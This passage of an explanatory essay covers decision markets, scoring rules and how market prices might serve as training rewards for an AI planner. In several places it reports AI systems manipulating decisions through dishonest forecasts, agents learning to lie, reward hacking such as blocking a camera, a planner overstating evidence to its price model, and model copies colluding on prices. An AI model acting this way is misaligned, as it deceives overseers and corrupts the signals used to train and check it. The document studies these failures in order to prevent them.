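*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.91 without the extra care and 0.84 with it. A forecaster who cares only about the score would claim that extra care raises the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

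An asymmetric rule can solve the problem for a single forecaster. If the city adds a bonus of 1 point whenever it meets the target, an honest forecast scores 1 + p² on average, which is 1.36 for plan A and 1.01 for plan B, so the forecaster now benefits if the city adopts the better plan. To set the bonus, the city must specify how much it values each outcome. That is easy with one asthma target, but Hudson points out that it is very hard for AI systems whose actions could have many kinds of consequences.

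The bonus also fails in a market, where traders earn only the difference between two scores. Both scores include the bonus, so it cancels out. Traders therefore want the city to adopt the plan whose forecast they can correct most. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who must hire one of two programmers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that the first would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that the second would. A trader agrees with the second figure but believes the first should be 70%. Raising the first forecast to 70% earns nothing, because the manager will still hire the second programmer and cancel all bets on the first. But if the trader also falsely lowers the second forecast below 70%, the manager will hire the first programmer, and the trader will profit from the correction.

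Another trader can undo that lie at a profit by raising the second programmer's forecast back to 80%. An inflated forecast is harder to undo. Suppose plan A trades at 50 cents, which everyone agrees is right, while plan B trades at 30 cents and one trader knows it should be 45. If this trader raises plan B to 51 cents, the city will adopt it. Under the quadratic rule, the trader expects to gain 0.0189 points by doing this, but would gain nothing by honestly correcting the price to 45 cents. A second trader who knows the truth has no reason to lower plan B to 45 cents, because the city would then switch to plan A and cancel the trade.

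### Giving every plan a chance

Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose by a weighted lottery in which every plan has some chance, and to divide each payment by the probability of the plan that the lottery picks. Let d and e be the probabilities of picking plans A and B, and let S and T be the average scores that the forecaster expects on each. The forecaster's expected pay is

d × (S/d) + e × (T/e) = S + T

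The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them and maximises S and T by forecasting honestly for both plans. Reporting 5% for plan A when the truth is 60% now lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.55², or about 0.30 points.

Suppose the city gives the plan with the higher forecast a 95% chance of being chosen and the other plan 5%. If the lottery picks plan A, the city multiplies the forecaster's score by about 1.05. If it picks plan B, the city multiplies the score by 20. An honest forecaster receives an average of 0.80 when plan A is picked and 18.2 when plan B is picked, or 1.67 overall. The city's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%, so it gives up 2.5 percentage points to get honest forecasts. With odds of 99% to 1%, it would give up only half a point, but it would have to multiply the score by 100 on the rare occasions when the lottery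 picked plan B.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a payment rule can give forecasters a strict reason to report their true beliefs about every plan only if every plan has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters agree about plan A but disagree about plan B, which the city will certainly reject, any given report earns both of them the same amount on average. No payment rule can therefore give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief about plan B.

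The sponsor's budget limits how small the chances can be. Take two markets that use the logarithmic market maker from the asthma example, with b at $10,000. Both open at 50 cents, and trading ends at 60 cents for plan A and 10 cents for plan B. Before payouts are divided by each plan's chance of being picked, the sponsor could owe traders up to $1,823 on plan A and $5,878 on plan B. With a budget of $100,000, plan A needs a chance of at least 1.8% and plan B at least 5.9%. Chen and colleagues recommend giving all the remaining probability to the best plan, so plan A would get 94.1%. Plan B, which traders rated worse, needs the larger minimum chance because the sponsor would owe them more if the lottery picked it and they turned out to be right.

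In Wang and Pfeiffer's equivalent for shares, a winning "Yes" share pays $1 divided by the chance that its plan is selected. If plan B has a 5% chance of selection, a share that costs 10 cents pays $20 when the lottery picks plan B and the city meets the target. The lottery picks another plan 95% of the time, and the buyer then gets no refund and loses the 10 cents. Buyers can lose only what they paid, but the sponsor's possible loss has no fixed limit. A "Yes" share and a "No" share in plan B together cost $1 and have a 5% chance of paying $20, and traders can buy as many of these pairs as they like. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

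These guarantees apply only to traders who care about average winnings rather than risk, and who treat each trade separately. A trader who plans to trade twice might mislead the others first and then profit by correcting them. The city must also be willing to carry out a bad plan when the lottery picks it. Chen and colleagues say this is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who prefers faster programmers. Hudson adds that rare choices need a lot of training data, since a plan with a 5% chance of being picked will produce only about 50 results in 1,000 decisions.

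The lottery for removing selection bias is more credible because it includes only plans that reviewers accept. Its odds are fixed, so traders can't affect which bets stand, and the sponsor doesn't need to divide payments by probabilities to keep traders honest. The lottery doesn't protect prices for plans that never enter it.

### The refund problem

In an ordinary decision market, a rich trader can block a plan for free. If the liquidity parameter b is $10,000, and plan A trades at 55 cents and plan B at 45, buying about $3,200 of "No" shares pushes plan A down to 40 cents. The city then adopts plan B and refunds the trade, so the trader can use the same money against the next plan. Traders who believe in plan A can push its price back up, but only if they are willing to bet more than their opponent.

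A commenter on the 2017 post that treated a futarchy as an agent called this "the futarchy exploit". The commenter said it also explains a failure in a theoretical AI design whose beliefs come from a market among simple programs. When this AI can take either $5 or $10, one program can bet that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The AI then takes the $5, so nobody tests the claim and the program gets its money back.

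Chen and colleagues' lottery makes the attack costly, because plan A always has some chance of selection. If plan A's true chance of success is 55%, an attacker who pushes its price from 55 to 40 cents loses about $460 on average, whatever the odds in the lottery. If plan A has only a 5% chance of selection, the attacker loses about $64,000 when the lottery picks it and it succeeds. Someone with a large enough interest in plan B might still accept the average loss of $460 to damage plan A.

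Another commenter replied with a different design, in which investors put money behind policies instead of forecasts. The city picks each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. If the chosen policy falls short of the best possible outcome, its backers lose an amount that depends on the shortfall, and this money goes to the backers of the other policies. The idea comes from EXP3, a standard algorithm for making repeated choices when only the result of the chosen option is visible.

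Suppose each plan has $5,000 behind it, and backers lose 10% of their money whenever the city picks their plan and it misses its target. If plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 10%, plan A's backers lose an average of $100 a round and gain an average of $225. Over many rounds, plan A attracts more money and the city picks it more often. An opponent of plan A would have to put money behind plan B and lose some of it whenever the city picked plan B and it failed. The commenter concedes that investing would be risky even for people who knew exactly what would happen, and in this example plan A's backers lose money in one round in five.

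The commenter suspected that it would be best to choose with the policy market and run a decision market alongside it to reduce the effect of luck, but offered no proof. Learning under this design also requires many rounds, and each round of the asthma programme takes five years.

### Paying for the recommendation

A city that only wants to know which plan to adopt could skip the forecasts. Hudson describes a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), who show that a decision maker can get the best action by letting an expert choose it and paying the expert in proportion to the benefit. If the city pays $1,000 for meeting its target, an expert who chooses plan A expects $600 and one who chooses plan B expects $100.

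The city doesn't need a lottery, but it has to put a value on every outcome, and it learns little about why plan A is better. If it paid extra for accurate forecasts of other details, such as which hospitals will improve, the expert would have a reason to choose a plan that makes those details easy to predict. Hudson also warns that this method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report. An AI adviser on this contract would gain from falsified hospital records, as would a planner with an outcome reward.

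Some experts already have a stake in the choice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes payments that cancel out this stake and leave the expert with the incentives of an ordinary scoring rule. If an inhaler company would earn an extra $50,000 from plan B, the city could pay it $50,000 for forecasts that lead to plan A. In the basic version, the city has to know exactly how much the company stands to gain, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate.

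### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's own solution lets the decision maker choose the best action with certainty without having to value every outcome. It needs at least two forecasters, and each earns its own score minus the others' average score, so with two forecasters, one gains whatever the other loses.

Suppose both know that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B 10%. If both are honest, each expects to earn zero whichever plan the city adopts, so neither gains by steering the city towards the more predictable plan. The city takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan, then adopts the plan with the highest figure. This rule makes joint lies unstable:

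- If both forecasters report 5% for plan A, the city adopts plan B. Either of them could report 60% for plan A instead, which would make the city adopt it, and expect to win about 0.30 points from the other.
- If both report 90% for plan B, the city adopts it. Either could report 10% instead. The city would still adopt plan B because of the other forecast, and the honest forecaster would expect to win 0.64 points.

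Hudson proves that the city adopts the best plan in every equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster would gain by changing only their own. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee this result. Hudson concludes that such honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers will have to build in the incentive.

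The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by exaggerating plan B's chances. Suppose both forecasters know that plan A has a 50% chance, but one knows that plan B has a 45% chance while the other thinks it is 30%. The better-informed one can report 51% for plan B. The city then adopts the worse plan, and that forecaster expects to score 0.0189 points, compared with zero for telling the truth. This is a serious limitation for a market, because a city opens one to combine what different people know.

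Forecasters who share an outside interest are also a problem. If an inhaler company employs both of them, they can tell the same lie about plan A, and each will score exactly zero. Adding one independent forecaster would be enough to make the lie lower their scores.

The city may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast when two forecasters disagree. It can average the two forecasts instead, and the theorem still holds if the city ranks plans by something like their chance of success. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average enough to change the decision. Hudson says the theorem still holds in that case if the forecasters can cooperate, because all the others could together profit at the expense of anyone whose lie had kept the city from the best plan.

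### Honest forecasts for plans nobody adopts

Zero-sum scoring leads the city to choose the right plan, but a developer training a planner also needs accurate prices for the plans the city rejects, because those prices are rewards too. Forecasters have no reason to lie about a rejected plan but little reason to be accurate about it. Hudson considers an AI system that learns from the predicted outcomes of its proposals, and warns that manipulated forecasts would train it to propose actions that are easy to predict rather than ones the developers want.

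The city can fix this by occasionally choosing at random among only the plans it would be willing to adopt. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions on the lottery, forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about every plan that might be picked. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one lets the city rule out catastrophic plans entirely. It works because competition between forecasters already makes it unprofitable to misrepresent a plan to keep it out of the lottery.

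Another option is for the city to pick a plan that the forecasters disagree on, whenever there is one. In theory, this makes them honest about every plan, so they never disagree and the city always adopts the best one. In practice, forecasters will differ by a percentage point on almost every plan, so the city would choose more or less at random.

Having many plans is less of an obstacle. Hudson shows that a decision maker can repeatedly split the plans into two groups, ask for forecasts on each group and discard the group with the worse forecast. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 plans.

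Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecasts it liked best. The forecasting models were trained on their accuracy for the chosen action, and the training accounted for how each forecast changed the choice, which gave the models a direct incentive to manipulate the decision maker.

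With ordinary scoring, the models steered the decision maker towards predictable actions, so they became the most accurate on whichever action it chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, which is when the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

Hudson tried two ways of creating a competitor. The first used an exact copy of the model, treated as fixed during training. The second randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts. Both prevented manipulation about equally well. In another experiment, which started with models that had already learned to manipulate, using slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more completely than only taking away the incentive. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score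 or added more forecasters.

The simulation shows that zero-sum training can work even when two forecasts differ slightly, which the theorem doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence about forecasters with very different knowledge, because one model made both forecasts after seeing the same situation. Hudson proposes studying more complex environments and differences in information next.

### Scoring something the choice cannot change

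Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study the wider problem of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Othman and Sandholm considered forecasts that influence outcomes by changing a decision. But a published forecast of rising asthma admissions could also persuade residents to fill their prescriptions, whichever plan the city adopts. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast is always possible if it is conditional on the variables through which it affects the outcome, which here would include the residents' response as well as the plan. However, they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to elicit that forecast.

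One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster according to an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. The average quadratic score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The last term measures the forecaster's mistake. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the plan's outcome is, and it made plan B attractive in the first example.

Two results can separate them. Suppose two similar cities adopt the same plan, and x and y record whether each meets its target. If the results are independent, the payment

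1 − (r − x)(r − y)

has an average of 1 − (r − p)². An honest forecaster expects exactly 1 point for plan A and 1 point for plan B, and so has no reason to prefer either. If both cities depend on the same national economy, the results are not independent, and the forecaster will again prefer some plans to others. The method also works only for a single forecaster. Traders who earn the difference between two scores would still want the city to adopt the plan on which they have most to correct.

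*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a different approach, which does work with a sequence of traders. It scores forecasts against evidence that exists before the decision. Suppose the city has run a small confidential trial of one of the plans. Traders forecast what such a trial would show for each plan, and the city scores them on the trial it ran. Their pay doesn't depend on which plan the city adopts, so the city can simply adopt the best one.

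In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for a good option and one third for a bad one. If the asthma trial were equally reliable, a trader who gave plan A a 60% chance of success would forecast a 53.3% chance of a favourable trial. If the same trader gave plan B a 10% chance of success, the forecast would be 36.7%. The city can recover the original probabilities by tripling each forecast and subtracting 100 percentage points.

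Traders could collect their money as soon as the city published the trial, instead of waiting five years. But noisy evidence weakens their incentives. Correcting the estimate of plan A's chance of success from 55% to 70% moves the trial forecast by only 5 points instead of 15, so under the quadratic rule the correction earns one ninth as much. The city would need nine times the subsidy to restore the original incentive.

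A city without its own evidence has two other options. It could give one adviser a share of its eventual gains in return for evidence, then use that evidence to score everyone else. Or it could ask two people for evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks if they seem to agree blindly. In all three versions, the evidence must be independent of what the traders know, apart from what both reveal about the plan, and the people who supply it must not collude with those who forecast it.

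For an AI planner, the choice of evidence matters as much as the scoring. If the trial lasts three months, the price forecasts only three-month results. A planner trained on that price would learn to write plans that start well, and traders would lose nothing if the benefits faded in year two.

### Agents that learned from market payments

Wang and Pfeiffer also tested decision-market payments as a training reward in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). Simple learning agents acted as traders in a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which only the chosen option's result is visible.

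Each round had two urns and a decision maker who wanted to pick a "red" one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each agent drew one ball without showing it to the others, then updated the previous agent's forecast for both urns. The decision maker picked the urn with the better final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. Agents earned their improvement in the logarithmic score, divided by the probability of picking the urn that was chosen, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

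The researchers compared groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with a single agent that saw all the balls. The final forecasts were close to the best possible in both arrangements, and the decision maker did about equally well with either. Only the single agent needed more training as the number of balls grew. Both arrangements fell short of the ideal result because the decision maker deliberately picked the worse-looking urn 10% of the time.

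The researchers then let the decision maker always pick the urn with the better forecast. A single agent could now gain by lying, but in most runs it learned to be honest and earned less reward than it could have. In other runs, it learned that after drawing a red ball from one urn, it should give the other urn a worse forecast than it believed. It never learned to do this after drawing a blue ball, when the lie would have to be much bigger. A lie too small to change the decision only lowers the agent's reward, so training by small steps never reached one big enough to raise it.

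With three agents, the first learned to exaggerate its forecasts for both urns, and the other two learned to correct it. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the lottery, but the first agent took most of the reward. A developer who checked only the final forecasts would have missed the manipulation.

These experiments show that decision-market payments can train traders to be honest when the decision maker randomises. They are less reassuring about a developer who doesn't randomise, because the agents had only a handful of adjustable numbers and found lies by trial and error, whereas a language model could read the payment rule and work out which lies would be profitable. The results of each draw were also available immediately, so the experiments did not test the effect of a five-year delay.

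### Which repair suits which market

Lotteries, compensation, proxies and zero-sum scores are all ways of scoring advice on something the advice cannot change, but they rest on quite different assumptions. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes them as interchangeable.

| Method | Information it requires | What collusion can do | Randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with scaled payments | Traders' own beliefs | Colluders who lie still lose money on average | Every plan needs a chance |
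| Money behind policies | Investors' own beliefs, over many rounds | No analysis so far | In proportion to the money |
| Share of the benefit | The city can value every outcome | Little, with one adviser | None |
| Zero-sum scores | Forecasters know the same things | They can all tell one lie for free | Only for honest forecasts on plans the city would otherwise reject |
| Estimated gap | Independent results from the same plan | Little, with one forecaster | None |
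| Proxy | Evidence independent of what traders know | Leaked evidence ruins the scores | None |

For the asthma planner, the best choice is probably the lottery among plans that reviewers have accepted. It lets the pharmacist and the school nurse contribute different knowledge, it produces honest prices for losing plans, and the developer already needs it to remove selection bias. Zero-sum scoring suits a developer who trains several AI forecasters on the same documents, because the forecasters have nearly the same information and don't need a profit to take part. A developer could consider a proxy when they cannot wait for outcomes and have evidence which traders can neither see nor influence.

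A developer can check whether traders are distorting prices to influence which plan is chosen by having them price the same plans twice on the same day. The traders know that the highest price will win in the first market and that a fixed lottery will decide in the second. If plan A trades at 40 cents in the first market and 55 cents in the second, someone may be pushing its price down to keep it from being chosen. A more direct test is possible when the developer knows what every option would have achieved. On a programming problem, the developer can run all the proposed solutions and check whether the forecasts for the rejected ones were as accurate as the forecast for the winner.

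## Turning market prices into a training signal

With a fair lottery and honest traders, the developer can get a trustworthy price for one asthma plan. Training a planner takes a great many such prices, in a loop:

1. The planner reads about a city and writes several plans for it.
2. A market, or a model that stands in for one, prices each plan on the condition that the lottery picks it.
3. A training update makes the planner more likely to write plans like the ones with the highest prices.
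4. The lottery picks a few plans, and cities carry them out.
5. Years later those contracts settle, and the developer uses the results to retrain the forecasters.

The first three steps can repeat thousands of times before the fifth happens once.

To update the planner, a developer could use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the AI company DeepSeek that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the planner writes four plans for one city, and they trade at 40, 50, 55 and 75 cents. The average is 55, so training discourages the first two plans and encourages the fourth, while the third has no effect. Because all four plans are for the same city, the planner gets no extra reward if the city's prosperity raises every price.

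Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. If four plans for another city trade at 49.9, 50, 50 and 50.1 cents, a difference of a tenth of a cent counts for about as much as 18 cents did in the first city. Differences that small are noise, so the developer should leave out the division.

### The bill for 100,000 markets

With b at $100, the market maker can lose at most $69 on a market. If the planner writes 100,000 plans during training and each gets its own market, the market maker could lose up to $6.9 million. Deploying only one plan in 1,000 cuts the maximum loss to about $6,900, because only 100 markets settle and the exchange refunds the rest. But the prices in the other 99,900 markets can't then be checked against outcomes.

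As in the deployment lottery, settling so few markets reduces traders' expected profits. To restore them, the sponsor would have to make b 1,000 times larger, and the 100 markets that settle could then cost the sponsor $6.9 million. If b started at $10,000, the same increase could cost $693 million.

One trader would also need about eight years of full-time work to spend ten minutes on each plan. The AI forecaster whose estimate about colds cost $8 would cost $800,000 to run once on every plan, but copies of it can work in parallel.

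A developer therefore needs either AI traders, which still bet against each other, or a learned price model, which reads a plan and estimates its price without any trading. Whichever it uses must be accurate on plans that nobody will ever try. The 100 results are a weak test of that accuracy. If about half of plans succeed, the success rate among 100 of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a model that overrated every plan by 5 points would be hard to distinguish from an accurate one.

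### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Several groups have trained forecasters on resolved events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with a language model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that the company Lightning Rod Labs generated automatically. *FutureWorld* describes the project as using the quadratic score and more than 110,000 questions, all of which it wrongly attributes to Polymarket.

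For each question, the model received news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. It was trained on the questions in date order, and on each only once, because repeated passes would have taught it the answers.

The researchers then tested the model on 1,265 later questions and measured its average squared error. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The original model scored 0.215, and the trained one scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its answers. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

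The trained model's forecasts still contained some information that the market prices did not. In a simulation where it bought one share on every question, the model made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. So the model might be useful as one trader among many, but replacing the market prices with its forecasts would have reduced accuracy.

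Turtel and colleagues also found that the training method can undermine a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries two answers, 90% and 100%. Under the quadratic rule, the 100% answer scores 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so the 90% answer scores better on average. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes a lead of 0.01 count as much as a deficit of 0.19. Because the 100% answer scores higher nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards certainty.

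With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share dropped to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for both, which made these failures less common but did not eliminate them.

*FutureWorld* trains on events that have not happened yet, so the model cannot have already read the answers. Every evening its software collects about 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, which the software stores. A day later the software looks up the results, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

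The main weakness is that the software discarded questions whose answers it could not retrieve at the scheduled time, an average of 35.65% of them. This probably does little harm for football scores, but it could bias training on the asthma contract, since a city with bad results might be slow to publish them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a similar reward with the logarithmic score and has a separate resolver decide the outcome, which is sensible when the forecaster could gain from a favourable ruling.

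Neither approach lets the developer train quickly on five-year outcomes, so the developer would have to use old asthma programmes whose results are already known. But a recent language model's training data may include those results. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that a model that remembers the answer gains little from learning to search or reason. It suggests using past events that models recall poorly, and small local health programmes might qualify.

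### Forecasters trained on prices

A market price can serve as the training target before the outcome is known. It can also be a better target than the outcome itself, because a single outcome depends a lot on luck. If a plan with a 55% chance of success fails, a reward based on the outcome favours the lowest forecast, even one of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* measures how much this luck matters. The thesis uses school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model received more reward the closer it came to the right answer. In another, it was rewarded for coming close to a random draw of either 0 or 100, where a right answer of 30 meant a 30% chance of drawing 100. The first version produced right answers about 75% of the time. The second averaged about 65% after 512 examples, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for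 writing its answer in the correct format.

The thesis then trained small models to match the prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up closer to those prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A separate attempt to train on outcomes produced a model that answered 50% to every question. According to a note added to the thesis, the outcome experiments used GRPO with the harmful division, so the comparison probably understates how well training on outcomes works.

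Each model read a short news summary written by another AI system. The summary for a market on whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire wrongly claimed that they already had, in a way that settled the question. The trained model answered 100%, while the market was at 0.6%. An asthma planner could exploit the same weakness by describing weak evidence as settled, because it writes much of the text that the price model will read. The price model should therefore get its evidence elsewhere and treat the plan only as a description of what the city would do.

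*Advancing Event Forecasting* recommends training on market prices for rare kinds of event and on outcomes for common ones. It also proposes using a later price to train a forecaster on an earlier question. For an asthma plan, the price in year two would reflect two years of admissions data and be available three years before the contract settles. Thinly traded markets should count for less in training, because a few careless bets can set their prices.

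A price model needs real markets to learn from. If people traded in markets on 200 of the 100,000 plans, with b at $10,000, and every market settled, the sponsor would risk losing about $1.4 million. The model could learn from those 200 prices and estimate the rest, although 200 examples are few for a subject as varied as public health.

### Comparisons with people

The best AI forecasters are now much stronger than the 14-billion-parameter model. The near tie in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament rested on about fifty questions, so Astral Codex Ten also looked at longer trends. Metaculus had estimated that adding software to organise a forecasting system's searches and divide up its work helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Extending the trend to July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated scores on Metaculus's scale of about 31 points for the best systems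 and 36 for the top professionals, with parity about six months away. Some people in the field thought this underestimated the AI systems.

Individual results vary a lot. Preseen's AI beat every human entrant in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, but one of Preseen's entries ranked 40th partway through the summer tournament. These contests provide little evidence about five-year forecasts.

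AI forecasters have one advantage over traders because a developer can ask them what effect plan F would have if somebody made the city adopt it, instead of how often it succeeds in cities that choose it. Astral Codex Ten makes this point but notes that there is no secure way to grade the answer. The deployment lottery would provide one, at least for the few plans it selects.

### Training the actor

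All of this work trains systems to forecast, but the planner has to learn to act on somebody else's forecast. No published experiment appears to have used conditional market prices to train such a planner. The closest case comes from research on scientific ideas.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first trained a judge model. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching each paper with one from the same field and period that had clearly more or fewer citations. They gave the judge both papers' titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. Their 30-billion-parameter judge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data.

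They then used the judge to reward a second model, which reads a paper and proposes follow-up research. The model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is effectively a price reward, because it is available immediately and stands in for citations that would take years to accumulate.

A group of AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's. This shows that a forecaster can train an actor to write more appealing proposals, but not that the proposals would earn more citations, because the evaluation relied on other models' opinions. The judge may also be less accurate when scoring these proposals. It was trained on papers with clearly different citation counts, while several ideas from one model about one paper will be much more alike. It was also trained only on research that people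 had chosen to do. If strong laboratories favour certain topics, the judge may attribute the laboratories' success to the topic, much as the market attributed the effects of a good economy to a useless asthma centre.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar approach to advertising. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model and used it to train AdLlama, a system that writes advertisements. They also ran A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Advertisers learn within days whether people click, so a bad reward model would not stay in use for long. *RLHS* (2025) replaces the forecast with a simulation, in which a person or a language model sees how a chatbot's advice might turn out before rating it.

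Robotics comes closest to the complete loop. *Rollback* (2026) trains a robot's controller inside a learned model of the world. The software returns to an important decision, tries different actions from there and compares the results. Meanwhile, real robots carry out the task, and the results correct the model. *Rollback* warns that without these corrections, improvements inside the model may not transfer to real robots. A robot can test an action in seconds, whereas the asthma planner would wait five years for each correction.

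### How training finds the mistakes

A price model can be accurate on ordinary plans and still be a bad reward. Suppose the true chances of success for a planner's ideas average 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The price model is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the true chances. The table shows what happens when somebody picks the highest-priced of several plans, assuming normal distributions.

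| Number of plans | Average price of the winner | Average true chance of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 45% |
| 10 | 62 cents | 48% |
| 100 | 73 cents | 51% |
| 1,000 | 81 cents | 52% |

Increasing the number of plans from 10 to 1,000 raises the winning plan's price by 19 cents but its true chance by less than 4 points. The winner is usually one the model has overrated. Training has a similar effect because it repeatedly reinforces whatever earned the highest prices.

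The table shows the mild case, because random errors can't make the planner any worse, but systematic errors can. Suppose that past plans promising an independent evaluation succeeded more often because well-run cities tend to ask for one. A price model trained on those plans adds 8 cents to a plan's price for the promise. The planner learns to include the promise every time. It then learns to promise three evaluations and cut the section on repairing damp homes to make room, which raises the price but lowers the true chance of success.

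*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern in models trained on human feedback. As training continued against a learned reward, performance on a more reliable measure rose and then declined. Human traders would soon notice that every plan promised three evaluations and would sell, but a frozen price model would continue to assign those plans high prices.

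Heath used the camera task to test whether MONA still works when the approval comes from a learned model. In the original results, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5% of attempts, while one trained using MONA with exact approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with two small classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to cheating. The reward was the first estimate minus the second.

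The best run had no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its result doesn't show either that learned approval is safe or that it must be weak.

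One of Heath's classifiers had also been trained on examples of cheating, so it gave cheating lower scores. A price model for the asthma contract would instead be trained to predict recorded admissions, so it would score plan C higher for its observation clause if it recognised the clause's effect on that count.

### Catching a price model that has drifted

The easiest check is a second price model that is never used to supply the reward. The developer should build it from a different language model and different data, then use both models to price the planner's output every few hundred updates. If the training model's price has risen from 50 to 75 cents and the second model's price only from 50 to 55, most of the apparent improvement is probably false. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap will stop training. Choosing among many versions of the planner by their score on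 the second model would make that score another reward, and the chosen version could then be one that scores well because of the second model's errors.

Two models can still share a mistake, especially if they learned from the same old programmes. People should therefore trade a random sample of plans from each stage of training. If the model's prices typically differ from theirs by 15 cents in either direction, the average difference over 100 plans has a standard error of 1.5 cents, so a drift of 5 cents would be clear. With 100 settled contracts, the standard error would be 5 points, so comparing the model's prices with human prices is faster and more precise. But this comparison only shows whether the model agrees with people, who might be wrong, or might be right about plan C for the wrong reasons. Reviewers should read the plans with the biggest disagreements and a few that everyone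 prices highly.

Settled contracts remain the only way to check prices against real outcomes. A lottery with equal odds will mostly select ordinary plans, while the worst errors will be among the highest-priced ones. The developer could give high-priced plans a greater chance of selection, provided that reviewers have approved them and the odds are fixed in advance, and then weight the results to correct for the unequal odds.

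When a check fails, adding the overrated plans to the price model's training data will remove that error. Further training will then push the planner towards other plans that the price model overrates, so the checks have to continue for as long as the training does.

### When the planner and the traders are copies

Building the planner and the AI traders from the same language model would be convenient, but they would then tend to find the same arguments convincing. A planner that overestimates the effect of telephone reminders will propose them, and a trader with the same belief will pay too much for contracts that bet on their success, so the price can be wrong even if neither intends to distort it.

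Copies can also coordinate without exchanging messages. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) had four copies of one small language model act as rival sellers, in two pairs. Each saw the recent prices and profits in its own market and was told to maximise long-run profit. They charged more than the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. When the researchers removed the randomness from the copies' answers, all four behaved identically. The test was exploratory, and sellers have an obvious shared interest in high prices. A planner also wants a high price, but a trader is supposed to want an accurate one.

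That difference protects the market only if the trader optimises its own score alone. Suppose a system gives equal weight to the planner's reward and the trader's score. Under the quadratic rule, overpricing a plan by e raises the planner's reward by e and lowers the trader's score by e² on average. If the plan is overpriced by 15 cents, the gain is 0.15 and the average loss is 0.0225. If only one contract in 1,000 settles, the average loss falls to about 0.00002.

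The developer can multiply the trader's score to compensate. If the multiplier, after allowing for the chance of settlement, is k, the most profitable exaggeration is

e = 1/(2k)

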